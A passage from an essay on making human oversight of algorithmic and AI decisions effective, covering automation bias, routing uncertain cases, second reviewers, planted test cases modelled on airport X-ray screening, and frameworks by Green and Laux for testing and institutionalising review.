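A simple way to reduce the influence of advice on people's judgment is to ask for their judgment first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI either before or after giving their own view. Incorrect support affected their judgments, particularly when it came first. Green also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision.

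If the software records people's answers before and after they see the advice, the method also lets the deployer see how often they change their minds and, once outcomes are known, whether the changes were improvements. But it takes longer, because the person has to work through every case before seeing any advice. It also suits an advised decision-maker better than a gatekeeper. An official who must reach a decision before opening the system's draft is no longer just approving it, and the office loses much of the time it hoped to save.

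Another proposal is training, which doesn't slow down each decision. The EDPS advises employers to show staff examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. Green, citing two earlier works, accepts that training can reduce the bias but not that it can eliminate it. General knowledge of AI may not help. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it. Those with more familiarity were more confident but scored lower. Familiarity wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the clinicians may explain this, but being sceptical evidently doesn't mean being able to tell good advice from bad.

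### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If reviewers tire of approving correct outputs, a system could decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

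Suppose a benefits office uses this to sort 10,000 claims into five categories. At 95%, the correct category could be missing from the set for about 500 claims. If such a set contains only one category, nobody looks at the claim. If it contains two, an official who may only choose between them can't choose the correct one. The 95% is also an average over all claims, so the system could do much worse for a small group with unusual circumstances.

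If people review only the cases a system is uncertain about, they can't discover that it is confidently wrong about one kind of claimant. Sending them a random sample of high-confidence cases as well can reveal such errors. The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already be done, and that errors outside the sample stay hidden. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

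Some evidence favours dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding comes from comparing separate experiments, so the difference may have other causes. The earlier meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Dividing the work also has a legal drawback in Europe, because cases that a system decides alone are solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR and need an exception.

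### A second reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, which means that two people consider each case. The second person can review the first person's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing the other's view.

The effect of adding a second operator depends on who can override the system. Suppose the operator in the earlier example, who catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of correct ones, is joined by another with the same rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

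| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, either can override | Two reviewers, both must agree to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| False override rate | 2% | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Final errors per 10,000 if the system makes 500 | 490 | 556 | 424 |
| Final errors per 10,000 if the system makes 100 | 258 | 428 | 88 |

Letting either of the two reviewers override an output catches more wrong outputs but produces more errors in total, because the reviewers also overturn more correct ones. Requiring both to agree before overriding leaves most wrong outputs in place, but it is the only arrangement here that improves on the better system.

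This counts all errors as equally bad. The AI Act's rule on biometric identification lets either reviewer stop a match, which makes sense if acting against the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. A second reviewer also helps less if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and not at all if they always do.

### Planted test cases

None of these remedies measures how many errors a deployer's reviewers catch, but a method used at airports does. Airport X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real luggage, and screeners don't know when this will happen. The software records whether the screener finds the item and gives feedback immediately. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few of these items, and those screeners must pass a test before they go back to work.

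*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items, and that screeners in earlier studies found about 80 to 90%. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers stopped a planted dangerous command, but the screeners were trained for this one task and knew that planted items would keep coming.

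Planted cases may also improve detection, because screeners see threats more often and can learn from regular feedback on the ones they miss.

Tests that use planted images have to be realistic to measure anything useful. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot bad editing will score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

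A benefits office could do the same by adding invented claims with wrong draft decisions to the ordinary queue, as long as the software stops those decisions from taking effect. It would need a fair number of them to estimate how often an official catches errors. If an official catches 40% of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could lie between about 26% and 54%. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The office would also have to plant correct drafts, or it would reward officials who reject every draft. To look for discrimination, it could plant pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's sex or name and compare how officials treat them.

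Planted cases only measure how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They would not include an unforeseen fault like the one in Allegheny County's scores. Even so, an organisation that relies on human approval seems to have little reason not to measure how often its reviewers catch planted errors, unless it expects the result to be embarrassing.

### Evidence before adoption

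Green would make agencies produce evidence that review works before they use an algorithm for important decisions. Under "institutional oversight", the agency would have to go through the following steps:

1. **Check for red lines.** Some uses, such as predictive policing, may be so unjust that neither greater accuracy nor better review could make them acceptable.
2. **Decide whether the task suits an algorithm.** This depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests and openness about the code, the data and how the algorithm was developed.
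3. **Test people and the algorithm together.** Laypeople use the algorithm in an experiment first, since such studies are quick and show common problems. Practitioners then use it under similar conditions. The agency goes ahead only if decisions improve and people can do the oversight it expects of them.
4. **Plan how to monitor its use.** The agency might, for example, record overrides and look for racial disparities.
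5. **Publish the case and win approval.** In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public report and meeting. State and federal agencies could invite and answer public comments, as they do for new regulations.

The second step has four possible results.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
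|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Cost is an obvious objection to testing human review. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare experiments with checklists, which include questions such as whether there is a stop button and whether staff have heard of automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with reviewers who catch no mistakes. Experiments need specialists and may need repeating when the software or staff change, and their results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist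 gives no clear answer. A government that can't afford to test a safeguard probably shouldn't depend on it, and Green would limit the cost by requiring the full process only for high-stakes decisions.

Delay can also do harm, because people remain subject to the old process while an agency runs tests, and that process may be worse. Green replies that the agency can improve its decisions in other ways in the meantime. That is true, but those improvements may not help everyone whom a good tool would have helped. The Colorado child-welfare trial suggests a better answer. The county introduced its tool for a random half of households and learned from the comparison while staff were already using the tool.

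A trial like that also helps answer the objection that new systems have no track record. Laboratory studies can mislead because participants acting as judges face no press criticism if they release the wrong person. Green's framework deals with this mainly through monitoring after adoption. For software that changes every few months, monitoring may well matter more than the original tests, and approval should probably lapse if the agency stops monitoring.

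The most difficult objection is that people may have a claim to a human decision regardless of accuracy. Someone about to lose a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. Green would keep people in charge of decisions that need ethical judgment or attention to context, but would let a trustworthy algorithm make the others, warning that too much human involvement could make those worse. An office could partly reconcile these positions by giving every claimant a hearing with someone who has real authority, without claiming that this person will also catch errors efficiently. Experiments on accuracy can't determine whether a hearing after the decision is enough, because that is a moral and legal question.

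One weakness of public approval is that a council may readily approve a system that mostly affects people with little political influence. Outright bans and the courts would have to protect those people.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux, whose proposal EDPS summarises, starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by planning for failure and self-interest. Voters don't have to believe that ministers are honest, because elections, courts and a free press limit what dishonest ones can do. Laux applies this "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee algorithms, through six principles:

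- Organisations justify their use of the system in detailed reports.
- Overseers serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- Several people or bodies share important decisions.
- Each body has a narrow remit.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- Organisations disclose how oversight works, including the results of any tests of it.

This proposal overlaps with Green's but puts more weight on overseers' motives. It would have helped with Robodebt because the reviewers' employer wanted more debt notices, and an outside body without that goal could have examined how staff reviewed them.

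Some of the principles have drawbacks when applied to operators. Rotation suits auditors, but a radiologist or child-welfare screener who moves on every two years takes valuable experience with them. Distrusting operators can also discourage them from making the overrides that oversight depends on. This may have happened in Poland, where the software recorded every changed profile. An organisation that monitors its reviewers would therefore have to examine their approvals as closely as their overrides.
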